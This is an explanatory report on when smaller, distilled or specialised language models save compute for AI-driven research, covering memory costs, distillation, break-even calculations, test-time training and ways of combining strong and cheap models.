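The stored information can take up more memory than a small model does. Sadhukhan and colleagues report that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, occupies 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 gigabytes to store the information for 32,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version is more than 50 times larger but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

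If we count only the operations that use parameters, a 4-billion-parameter model can generate 24,000 tokens with the compute a 14-billion-parameter model needs for 8,000. When reading stored information uses most of the resources, the smaller model can generate only about 9,000. On competition mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model used fewer resources than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions to reach a given score, even a low one.

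This can reverse a developer's choice between the trillion-parameter model and a smaller one. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that doubling a model's size multiplied its stored information by 1.18 to 1.55 across four model families. The table shows the pace of research relative to the pace with the trillion-parameter model at equal hardware time, assuming that larger models follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the result using Forethought's estimate, then the result using the survey estimate.

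| What determines the cost of a token | Half-size model | Quarter-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 1.08 / 1.14 | 0.97 / 1.17 |
| Stored information, growing 1.55 times per doubling | 1.00 / 1.06 | 0.83 / 1.01 |
| Stored information, growing 1.18 times per doubling | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.70 / 0.85 |

In the last row, overtraining slows research under both estimates. A real system will usually fall between the first row and the lower two, depending on how long its texts are. Agents that read large codebases or many papers will be closer to the lower two.

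Sparse attention, in which the model reads only the parts of the earlier text that seem most relevant, can restore much of the small models' advantage. It let the smallest Qwen3 model process about 26 times as many tasks in the same time, according to estimates based on measurements of individual layers. Small models also do better on a personal computer that handles one request at a time, where loading the parameters often takes the most time.

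### How small is too small

The loss formula implies a minimum model size for reaching a given loss. With unlimited text, the data term disappears but the size term remains, so no model with fewer than about 163 billion parameters can match the trillion-parameter model's loss. That minimum is about 15% of the best size for the larger model's training budget. Harm de Vries suggested in 2023 that the limit was around 30%. By the corrected formula, a model at 30% of the best size can match the larger one but needs about 2.6 times the training compute. Sardana and colleagues saw no sign of a limit in their experiments, although these may not have gone far enough to reveal one.

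A model can also have a low average loss while lacking rare skills. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) studies this using a simplified model that learns 32 tasks at once and has room for a limited number of features, or useful patterns. The paper proves that the best use of this room is to keep the features with the highest utility, defined as how often the task appears multiplied by how much the feature helps with it.

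Suppose a common task makes up 20% of the training data, and its features help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. Multiplying these by 20% gives utilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.022, 0.0125 and 0.008. A rare task makes up 1% of the data, and its first feature also helps by 1, so that feature has a utility of 0.01. A model with room for four features uses them all for the common task, however long it trains. It needs room for a fifth to learn anything about the rare task.

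Small models in the experiments began to learn rare tasks, but training on common tasks soon overwrote what they had learned. Larger models kept enough of what they learned from a rare task to build on it the next time that task appeared.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, adding two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. The rarest appeared about once in every ten batches of training data. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks well enough to handle new examples. Spacing the examples further apart also made them harder to learn, even when their total number stayed the same.

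This matters for research because examples of specialist skills, such as interpreting a particular kind of battery measurement, probably make up a tiny part of general training text. But Huang and colleagues didn't test very large models or deliberately overtrained ones, and their artificial tasks were much simpler than real research skills. They also suggest making the rare task more common in the training data, which may take less compute than a larger model. A laboratory that wants a small model could therefore add more text from its own field and measure the model's performance on specialist tasks as well as its average loss.

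## Distilling and specialising small models

A laboratory that has a strong model can use it to train a small one, a process called distillation. The large model (the teacher) produces training material for the small one (the student), which then does as much of the work as it can handle.

### How distillation works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The laboratory collects questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check.
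2. The teacher writes one or more answers to each question.
3. A filter removes answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. The student trains on the rest, learning to predict each next token as in pre-training.

The teacher can supply bare answers, answers with reasoning, or token probabilities. If the next word could be "rises" (60%), "falls" (30%) or "varies" (10%), written text contains only one of them, while the probabilities include all three. But storing the full probabilities for 100 billion tokens of text would take 20 petabytes, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability.

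Reinforcement learning can train a small model without a teacher, using only a checker to score the model's attempts. But if none of those attempts succeed, the model has nothing to learn from, whereas a teacher can provide successful attempts to learn from.

On-policy distillation combines the two methods. The student writes the answers, so it practises on its own mistakes, and the teacher scores every token. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher reports only the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. The reward for that token is then:

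reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 50% probability, the reward is −2.3 when the teacher gives it 5% and +0.6 when the teacher gives it 90%. This feedback is far more detailed than a checker's, which is usually one score for a whole answer. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports that several recent open models use this method.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to process every token the student generates, which takes a lot of compute if the teacher is much larger. With a trillion-parameter teacher and a 50-billion-parameter student, distillation takes almost five times as many operations per token as reinforcement learning. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calls the extra compute marginal, but its teacher was only slightly larger than its student. The paper's mixture of distillation and reinforcement learning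 soon took less time per training step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student's reasoning became shorter, like the teacher's.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that training the student on text it wrote itself can help it on harder tasks and may reduce copying of the teacher's style. However, the learning rate and the formula for comparing the two models' probabilities explained substantially more of the differences in results. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 2,000 tokens of reasoning, so the relative importance of these factors could differ for long research tasks.

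### When distillation beats ordinary training

*Distillation Scaling Laws* compares ordinary pre-training with training a student from scratch on a teacher's token probabilities. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

If a teacher already existed, distillation gave a lower loss than ordinary training when the student's training compute was limited. Ordinary training caught up once the student had enough compute, and larger students needed more compute for this. If the budget also had to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was always better, so a developer should then spend all the compute on training the small model directly. Training a teacher may still make sense if it will be used for several students or has other uses.

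As a teacher model improves, its predictions become harder for a small student to match, and eventually the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a laboratory choosing between teachers can compare their losses first.

With the usual rules for compute, the total for a student with N_S parameters and a teacher with N_T is:

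compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Here D_S is the student's training text and D_T is the teacher's. The second term is the compute for running the teacher over the student's text. The third is the compute for training the teacher, which can be left out if the teacher already exists. With a 50-billion-parameter student, a trillion tokens and an existing trillion-parameter teacher, training the student takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP and running the teacher takes 2 × 10²⁴. The same total compute could train the student on 7.7 trillion tokens without a teacher. Distilling from a very large teacher throughout pre-training is therefore hard to justify unless the laboratory can reuse the teacher's output for many students.

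### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Distilling into a model that has already had ordinary pre-training takes far less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. It fine-tuned open models on about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. For the 600,000 reasoning examples, it generated several answers to each question and kept only correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read.

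DeepSeek had already made these examples to train R1 itself, so the students needed no extra output from a teacher. Training a 32-billion-parameter student took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass through the data.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
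| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of R1 on every test. The smallest student lost much more, keeping 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 26% on programming. It scored higher than GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but lower on science and programming, so a laboratory that tested it only on mathematics would overestimate its general ability.

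DeepSeek then tried reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student. Earlier attempts with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, led to longer and more repetitive answers but no meaningful gain on AIME. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did improve, scoring 22.3% against 7.9% for the ordinary version, but the student of the same size scored 55.5%.

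Distillation and reinforcement learning are closer in results from other developers. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares average scores and finds that distillation leads by 13.1 points at DeepSeek but only 1.8 at the French company Mistral. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and finds that the one trained by a newer reinforcement learning method averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests, ahead of DeepSeek's distilled model at 91.4%. Another model trained by reinforcement learning averaged only 85.1%, perhaps because its training questions were too easy. Both leading models scored above 90% on every test, so the tests may be too easy to show which is better at hard problems.

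The evidence supports distilling first when a good teacher is available, especially for models below about 10 billion parameters. A laboratory can still use reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek skipped that step for its distilled models but expected it to improve them substantially.

### Choosing the teacher's answers

A small student model may be unable to learn from the reasoning of the best available teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes cases in which small students learned more from a weaker teacher's shorter reasoning than from a leading model's long chains of thought.

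Shortening a teacher's answers may not help the student. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, a teacher penalised for long answers was about as accurate as an ordinary one but produced weaker students. Perhaps the penalty removed steps that a student needs, whereas a smaller teacher's reasoning is short because it is simpler. A laboratory can test this by training two trial students, one on a few thousand examples from each teacher.

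A small model can also help train a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, then trains a stronger model on the difference. The aim is to do the reinforcement learning on the small model, where attempts take less compute, and transfer the gains to the stronger one.

### When the student pays for itself

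Making a student is worthwhile only if it later saves more compute than it took to make. Take a teacher with a trillion parameters that writes 100 billion tokens for a student with 50 billion:

- The teacher's writing takes 2 × 10¹² × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The student's training takes 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²² FLOP.
- The total is 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The teacher uses 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token and the student uses 10¹¹, a saving of 1.9 × 10¹². After about 120 billion tokens, the savings equal the compute used to create the student. If the student needs five times as many tokens for the same task, it saves only 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per teacher token replaced. It must then replace about 150 billion teacher tokens to recover that compute, generating about 770 billion tokens of its own. A student that needs 20 times as many tokens uses as much compute per task as the teacher, so it never recovers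 the compute used to create it.

The general formula is:

break-even work = (2 × N_T × D ÷ a + 6 × N_S × D) ÷ (2 × N_T − 2 × k × N_S)

D is the number of tokens the student trains on, a is the share of the teacher's writing that passes the filter, and k is the number of student tokens that replace one teacher token. The table gives the break-even work in teacher tokens.

| Case | Compute to make the student | Break-even, k = 1 | Break-even, k = 5 |
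|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 billion training tokens, as for the R1 students | 9.9 × 10²¹ | 5 billion | 7 billion |
| 100 billion training tokens | 2.3 × 10²³ | 120 billion | 150 billion |
| 100 billion, plus pre-training the student on a trillion tokens | 5.3 × 10²³ | 280 billion | 350 billion |
| 100 billion, but only a quarter of the teacher's writing passes | 8.3 × 10²³ | 440 billion | 550 billion |

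The student must already be pre-trained, because 100 billion tokens is only two per parameter, far too few to train it from scratch. The figures also leave out the compute for checking the teacher's answers. Long texts raise the break-even point further, because they reduce the small model's compute advantage. If the student needs a tenth of the teacher's compute per token instead of a twentieth, the break-even point rises from 150 billion to 230 billion tokens.

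At a billion tokens per copy per year, 120 billion tokens is 120 copy-years of work. A project with 1,700 copies would finish that work in 26 days, but a group running ten copies would need 12 years. A small group should therefore use a student that someone else has trained, or train one on far less data.

Distillation gives the laboratory a third option. It could follow the training-heavy plan, then distil its 290-billion-parameter model into an open 29-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens generated by the teacher. That would take 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 7.5% of the inference budget. The rest would run about 16,000 copies of the student for a year, compared with 1,700 copies of the teacher.

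At p = 0.3, having 9.2 times as many copies makes research 1.95 times as fast. Switching to the student is therefore worthwhile if it does research more than about half as fast as the same number of copies of the teacher. If the student needs five times as many tokens as the teacher for a day's work, the laboratory can support only 1.8 times as many researchers, and the student has to be at least 83% as fast.

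### Specialists for one field or one step

A student doesn't have to learn everything the teacher can do. A laboratory might train one small model on battery chemistry, or another just to extract measurements from papers. Specialising addresses the weakness that Huang and colleagues found in small models, because a specialist's training data contains many examples of skills that are rare in general text.

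A small model specialised for one step can quickly save as much compute as it took to create. If the trillion-parameter teacher writes a billion tokens of examples for a 7-billion-parameter model, writing the examples and training the model take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The specialist saves that much after about a billion tokens, or one copy-year of work, provided that it needs no more tokens than the teacher.

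General-purpose student models may have been trained on very little data from the relevant field. Mathematics and code made up 75% of DeepSeek's training examples, and only 1.3% (10,124) were in its category for other science and engineering. A chemistry group using one of these models would probably need to add its own examples, and would need a way to check them.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that small models should handle much of the work of AI agents. Agents usually send every request to one large general-purpose model, although many requests are fairly simple. The paper outlines a procedure for moving these simpler requests to small models. It is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the break-even figures support its argument for steps that an agent repeats very often.

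The argument is weaker for open-ended research. Requests to reformat a table are all much the same, but explaining an unexpected result may require knowledge that nobody thought to include in the training data. Before training any specialists, a laboratory can check its agents' logs to see how much compute goes to repeated steps. If those steps take 20% of the compute, specialists can save at most 20%.

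### Training on the problem itself

The narrowest way to specialise a model is to train it on the one problem it has to solve. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve search for better programs but leave the model unchanged. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) adds reinforcement learning to this kind of search. At each step, the system picks 32 earlier programs and the model writes 16 revisions of each. A scoring program evaluates all 512 revisions, and training makes the more successful kinds more likely.

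The larger model had 8 billion parameters and was distilled from a later version of R1. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, it reached a total radius of 2.635983, compared with 2.635863 for AlphaEvolve, which used much larger models. It also improved the bound in the first autocorrelation inequality from 1.503164 to 1.503133 (lower is better), but only by starting from AlphaEvolve's solution. When it started from a basic program, it reached 1.5068, which beat the best human result of 1.5097 but not AlphaEvolve's.

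The table compares average scores over three runs with and without reinforcement learning.

| Problem | Model | With reinforcement learning | Without it, but with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.350 (200 steps) | 2.099 (600 steps) |
| Circle packing | 8 billion | 2.635984 (65 steps) | 2.635954 (100 steps) |
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 0.481 (100 steps) | 0.492 (300 steps) |
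| Hadamard matrix | 8 billion | 0.570 (65 steps) | 0.552 (100 steps) |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5 billion | 1.641 (200 steps) | 1.677 (600 steps) |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | 8 billion | 1.521 (65 steps) | 1.549 (100 steps) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently does better than search without it, even with fewer steps. An exception is the small model's average on the Hadamard problem, though its best single run was better with reinforcement learning. The comparison favours training because the trained runs used more compute. A step with reinforcement learning takes about four times as many operations as one without, and by that count the trained runs used 1.3 times as much compute with the small model and 2.6 times as much with the larger one. More search would probably not have closed most of the gaps, since the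 untrained runs had nearly stopped improving on most of the problems.

Model size mattered more than training on the problem. After 65 steps without training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.6354 on circle packing, far above the trained small model's 2.350. If their answers were equally long, the larger model also used less than half as much compute. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference in scores.

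### A specialist for $500

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, TTT-Discover, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model makes 512 attempts at a problem, trains on them, and repeats this 50 times, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run costs about $500, processes nearly 500 million tokens and takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is about half the number of tokens a copy is assumed to use in a year.

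Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise the average reward, but for a record only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover therefore maximises:

ln(average of e^(β × reward))

A larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. For example, one strategy might always earn a reward of 1, while another earns 3 in a tenth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The safe strategy has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. With β = 2, the formula gives 2 for the safe strategy and 3.7 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one.

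The next table compares the results with the best earlier solutions and with 25,600 independent attempts by the untrained model.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
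| Matrix program for an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set records on five of these six problems. It set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, circle packing, or a second chip-programming task. It matched the best known result on circle packing, and its program for the second chip task was not significantly better than the best human one. The gains on the mathematical problems are small, but people and other AI systems had already worked on those problems.

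In independent attempts, the untrained model got the matrix program to run in 5,352 microseconds. Letting the model build on its earlier solutions, still without training, cut this to 2,061. Adding training cut it to 1,203, below the best human time. But training without building on earlier solutions reached only 5,274, hardly better than no training. A laboratory should therefore set up a good search first and add training if the search stalls.

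These comparisons gave each method the same number of attempts, not the same compute. With the compute for a full TTT-Discover run, the untrained model could make about 100,000 attempts instead of 25,600. The extra attempts probably wouldn't close a fourfold gap in speed, but they might matter on the Erdős problem, where the untrained model had already beaten the earlier record with 25,600 attempts.

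Like FunSearch, the method needs a score that shows partial progress, so it can't yet handle most proofs. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, gets around this by generating variants of a hard theorem and training on those first. A high score may also fall short of what researchers want. A biologist who reviewed the single-cell result warned that better scores on such tests may not lead to new biological insights.

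### What small models may lose

Specialisation can make a model worse outside its field, but the results are mixed. In ThetaEvolve, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on circle packing also improved on other problems, though these also involved revising a program to raise a score. By contrast, the smallest model distilled from R1 is good at mathematics but poor at programming. Neither result shows how a model specialised in one science would do in another.

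A student can also inherit the teacher's errors. *Distillation Scaling Laws* warns that a student will pick up the teacher's biases even if the text it trains on has none. Filtering removes wrong final answers but not faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. If the teacher checks the student's work, it may accept the same faults.

Inherited errors also reduce the benefit of having many copies. If sharing a teacher raises the correlation between students' errors from 0.1 to 0.3, averaging their estimates can be at most as accurate as averaging about three independent ones, down from ten, however many students there are. Training different students with different teachers may help.

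Distillation can also reduce the variety of a model's ideas, which a laboratory needs if it relies on many attempts at each problem. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL divergence, which penalises a student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, but only mildly for leaving out things the teacher would write. If the teacher uses two methods equally often and the student uses only one of them, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Forward KL divergence would make it infinite.

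The R1 students kept at least some variety in their answers. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, the 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, the same as the 32-billion-parameter student's score with 64 answers. Voting can help this much only if the wrong answers differ from one another. But variety in answers to problems with known solutions may not carry over to research ideas.

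### Telling skill from style

A student model can learn to write like its teacher without learning to solve the problems. Its answers may have the same structure and confident tone, and may appear to check each step, so a person or model that only reads them can easily overrate the student. The following tests make the difference easier to see.

| Test | Result that suggests imitation |
|---|---|
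| Problems published after the training data | The student's score drops much more than the teacher's |
| Familiar problems with changed numbers or a missing condition | The student gives the familiar solution anyway |
| Problems harder than the training examples | The student falls behind the teacher quickly |
| A larger allowance of reasoning tokens | Answers get longer but not more accurate |
| Running the code or calculation | It fails, although a judge who read it approved |
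| A second student, trained on wrong solutions in the same style | It does nearly as well as the first |

Wang and colleagues ran a control similar to the last test, rewarding one model for producing revisions in the right format, whatever their scores. On the third autocorrelation inequality, this model averaged 1.678, no better than the untrained model's 1.677. The model rewarded for better solutions averaged 1.641, so its gain came from more than learning the format.

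The teacher should be tested on the same new problems as the student, because they may be harder than the old ones. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and 75% on the 2025 one, which appeared after its training. A five-point drop in a student's score would match its teacher's, but a 30-point drop would probably mean that much of the student's apparent skill came from problems it had already seen.

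## Combining strong and cheap models on one project

A laboratory that has both a strong model and a cheap one, such as a teacher and its distilled student, can use them on the same project. The strong model might plan the work and judge the results while many copies of the cheap one do the searching. The laboratory must then decide how much compute to give each model at each stage.

### Moving compute until the last unit adds the same

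The rule for splitting a budget between training and running also applies here. Compute should move from where the last unit adds the least output to where one more unit would add the most, until the last unit adds the same output everywhere.

Suppose a project has 100 units of compute. A strong model plans and checks, and cheap copies search. The project's output is the product of three quantities:

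- With x units of planning, a share x ÷ (x + 5) of the chosen directions are worth pursuing.
- With x units of search, the number of right results is proportional to √x.
- With x units of checking, the checker recognises a share x ÷ (x + 10) of the right results.

| Stage | First split | Gain in output from one more unit | Better split | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (strong model) | 10 | 3.1% | 20 | 1.0% |
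| Search (cheap model) | 80 | 0.6% | 52 | 1.0% |
| Checking (strong model) | 10 | 4.8% | 28 | 0.9% |

The better split raises output by 43% with the same compute. The strong model gets almost half the compute, but if it uses ten times as much per token, it processes only about 8% of the tokens.

The same comparison determines which model should do each stage. If the cheap model needed four times as much compute as the strong model to plan equally well, having it plan would lower the best possible output by about a third.

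A model should get no compute if its first unit of compute would add less than the other model's last one. But testing small changes can be misleading, because a strong model may need 5 units to finish any plan at all, which makes its first unit look worthless. A laboratory rarely knows in advance how much each unit will add, but it can move a tenth of the budget between stages on a few trial projects and compare the results.

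### A strong planner with cheap workers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans how to answer a complex question and gives parts of it to several workers. The workers search separately and report back, and the lead agent decides whether more research is needed. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

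The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic gives no comparison with equal token use, so the 90.2% improvement combines the benefits of more tokens, divided work and mixed models.

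Poor instructions can waste the work of every copy of the cheap model. When the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also started 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. The lead agent is also told to use one worker for simple fact-finding and more than ten only for complex research.

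Adding workers doesn't fix a bad plan. If a plan has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that all thousand workers following it will fail. A laboratory can give the plan to 5% of the workers first, which saves most of the search compute if the trial exposes a mistake. When workers return the same sources, make the same error or ask the same question, it can be a sign of poor instructions.

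The roles can also be reversed, with the cheap model running the project and calling the strong one for help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku, a small model, scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with Opus as an adviser. With the adviser, Haiku scored 29% lower than the mid-sized Sonnet working alone and cost 85% less. On a set of software repairs, Sonnet with an Opus adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less. But those advised runs also used a different prompt and had Sonnet's extended thinking turned off, so the adviser may not account for the whole difference.

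An adviser writes little, typically 400 to 700 tokens, but it may have to read a lot. Suppose a worker uses 100,000 tokens and halfway through consults an adviser that needs ten times as much compute per token. If the adviser reads all 50,000 tokens so far, the consultation takes five times as much compute as the worker's whole run. If it reads a 5,000-token summary instead, the consultation takes half as much compute as the run, but the summary may leave out the detail that matters.

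### When a strong researcher's attention is scarce

If a laboratory can switch its chips freely between models, it can give each task to whichever model does it with the least compute. A strong researcher's attention becomes scarce when the laboratory can't add another strong researcher. This may happen because one copy has to keep track of the whole plan, a provider limits access to its best model, or the planner is a person.

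The strong researcher should then do the work where its advantage is greatest, even if it is better at everything. Suppose it can write 5 plans or 10 analyses in an hour, while a cheap copy can write half a plan or 4 analyses. A plan takes the strong researcher as long as 2 analyses and the cheap copy as long as 8, so the strong researcher should plan and leave the analyses to the cheap copies.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of attention to divide among projects. When the leader divides it as well as possible, total output is:

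output = judgement^(1−β) × execution^β

Judgement is the leader's ability, and execution is the amount of work others do. With β = 0.6, the paper's benchmark value, ten times as much execution gives four times the output. If the cost of execution halves, the best amount of execution rises 5.7-fold, so each piece of work gets 18% as much of the leader's attention. Doubling the leader's judgement doubles both the best amount of execution and the output. Cheaper execution therefore makes the leader's judgement more valuable.

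Fourie's model describes human leaders and assumes a range for β instead of estimating it. Data through 2025 show no detectable effect of AI on the size of research teams, which Fourie attributes to slow adoption. The formula explains why attention becomes scarce, but a laboratory needs its own figures to work out when that will happen.

It can calculate these from its logs. If each worker asks for help 20 times a day and each request takes 3 minutes, one strong copy working around the clock can support 24 workers. If vague instructions double the number of requests, it can support only 12. Waits can become a problem even before the copy is fully busy. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, each one waits about 27 minutes on average when the copy is busy 90% of the time.

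### Cheap attempts first, then the strong model

The weak model can also try every problem first and pass only those it fails to solve to the strong model. In an earlier example, a weak model has an 8% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest, while a strong model has a 20% chance per attempt on every problem and uses ten times as much compute per attempt. We assume a perfect checker that uses no compute.

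The equal-output rule shows when to switch from the weak model to the strong one. The weak model's first attempt has a 4% chance of success per unit of compute, compared with 2% for the strong model. Each failure makes it more likely that the weak model can't solve the problem at all. After 14 failures, the chance that it can solve it is about 24%. Another attempt then has a 1.9% chance of success, so the strong model should take over.

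The laboratory solves 58% of the problems when it makes up to 14 attempts with the weak model and then up to two with the strong one, using an average of 23 units of compute per problem. With up to three attempts by the strong model alone, it solves 49%, using an average of 24 units per problem.

Some systems instead use a router, which predicts each task's difficulty and chooses a model before any attempt. Suppose a laboratory has 500 easy tasks that both models can solve and 500 hard tasks that only the strong model can solve, and each task needs one attempt.

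| Arrangement | Compute | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Perfect router | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| Router that misjudges 20% of both kinds | 5,500 | 900 |
| Cheap model first, strong model on failures | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The poor router uses exactly as much compute as the perfect one, because the hard tasks it sends to the cheap model offset the easy ones it sends to the strong model. A laboratory therefore can't detect the routing errors from total compute. It can detect them by also giving the strong model a random sample of the tasks the router judged easy, and counting how often only the strong model succeeds.

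It is hard to predict which tasks will be difficult, and Suvarna and colleagues found that a model's own confidence is a poor guide. Passing only failed tasks to the strong model avoids the prediction but requires a reliable checker. If the checker in the example accepted 5% of wrong answers, 25 hard tasks would never reach the strong model.

### Cheap generation with strong review

When no program can check the results, the strong model can review what copies of a weaker model produce. If it reads every attempt in full, reviewing can easily use more compute than producing the attempts.

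As before, a weak attempt takes 1 unit and succeeds 4% of the time, and a strong one takes 10 units and succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose the strong model also needs 10 units to review an attempt by either model, and its reviews are always correct. A simple automatic test could remove 95% of the wrong answers before this review, without rejecting any right ones.

| Who makes the attempts | Compute per right result, reviewing everything | Reviewing only what passes the simple test |
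|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 275 | 47 |
| Strong model | 100 | 62 |

The weak model uses less compute if its attempts go through the simple test first. Otherwise, the strong model should do the work itself. A laboratory should therefore track how much compute review uses and how many attempts the reviewer rejects. If review uses most of the compute budget and the reviewer rejects nearly everything, the laboratory needs a better first test or a better generator.

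Real reviewers also make mistakes. In the tests by Suvarna and colleagues, the strong model was better at solving the tasks itself than at picking out a small model's successful attempts.

### A mixture of generators

Different models can also attempt the same problems side by side. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the benefit with two problems and two configurations (combinations of model and settings). One configuration has a 10% chance per attempt of solving the first problem and a 1% chance of solving the second, and the other configuration has the reverse chances. Ten attempts per problem with one configuration solve 37.3% of the problems on average, while five attempts with each configuration solve 43.8%.

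The OSCA method learns the mix of configurations from practice problems. It first makes 50 attempts at each problem with every configuration. It then applies the equal-output rule to whole attempts, moving one at a time from one configuration to another as long as this raises the predicted success rate.

| Test and attempts per problem | Best single configuration | Equal mix | Learned mix |
|---|---|---|---|
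| Programming, 4 | 53.5% | 64.4% | 72.0% |
| Programming, 512 | 70.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning and other tasks, 8 | 65.2% | 59.0% | 67.0% |
| Reasoning and other tasks, 128 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% |

On programming, four attempts with the learned mix beat 512 with the best single configuration, a 128-fold reduction. The paper also claims a 25-fold reduction relative to the best single configuration on the other tasks, but its detailed results show a reduction that large only relative to the default configuration. The reduction relative to the best single configuration is less than twofold.

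A mixture helps most when its members fail on different problems. The programming mix varied the model, the programming language and the amount of randomness in the output. On the other tasks, restricting OSCA to one model removed its advantage. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing a separate mix for each programming problem, based on similar practice problems. At the smallest budget, this solved 65.7% to 68.8% of the problems, compared with 72.0% for a single shared mix. This is more evidence that routing individual problems is difficult.

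The scores assume a perfect checker, and the budget is measured in attempts, not compute. If the models differ greatly in size, the laboratory should divide each attempt's expected gain by the compute that attempt uses.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a search like FunSearch's, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, produces many candidate programs and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggests better ones. On more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

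FunSearch needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models, perhaps because it changes hundreds of lines of code at a time, while FunSearch changed 10 to 20. A stronger model also makes more sense when checking each candidate takes a lot of compute. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. It tests candidates on a small scale first, so weak candidates don't use up that time.

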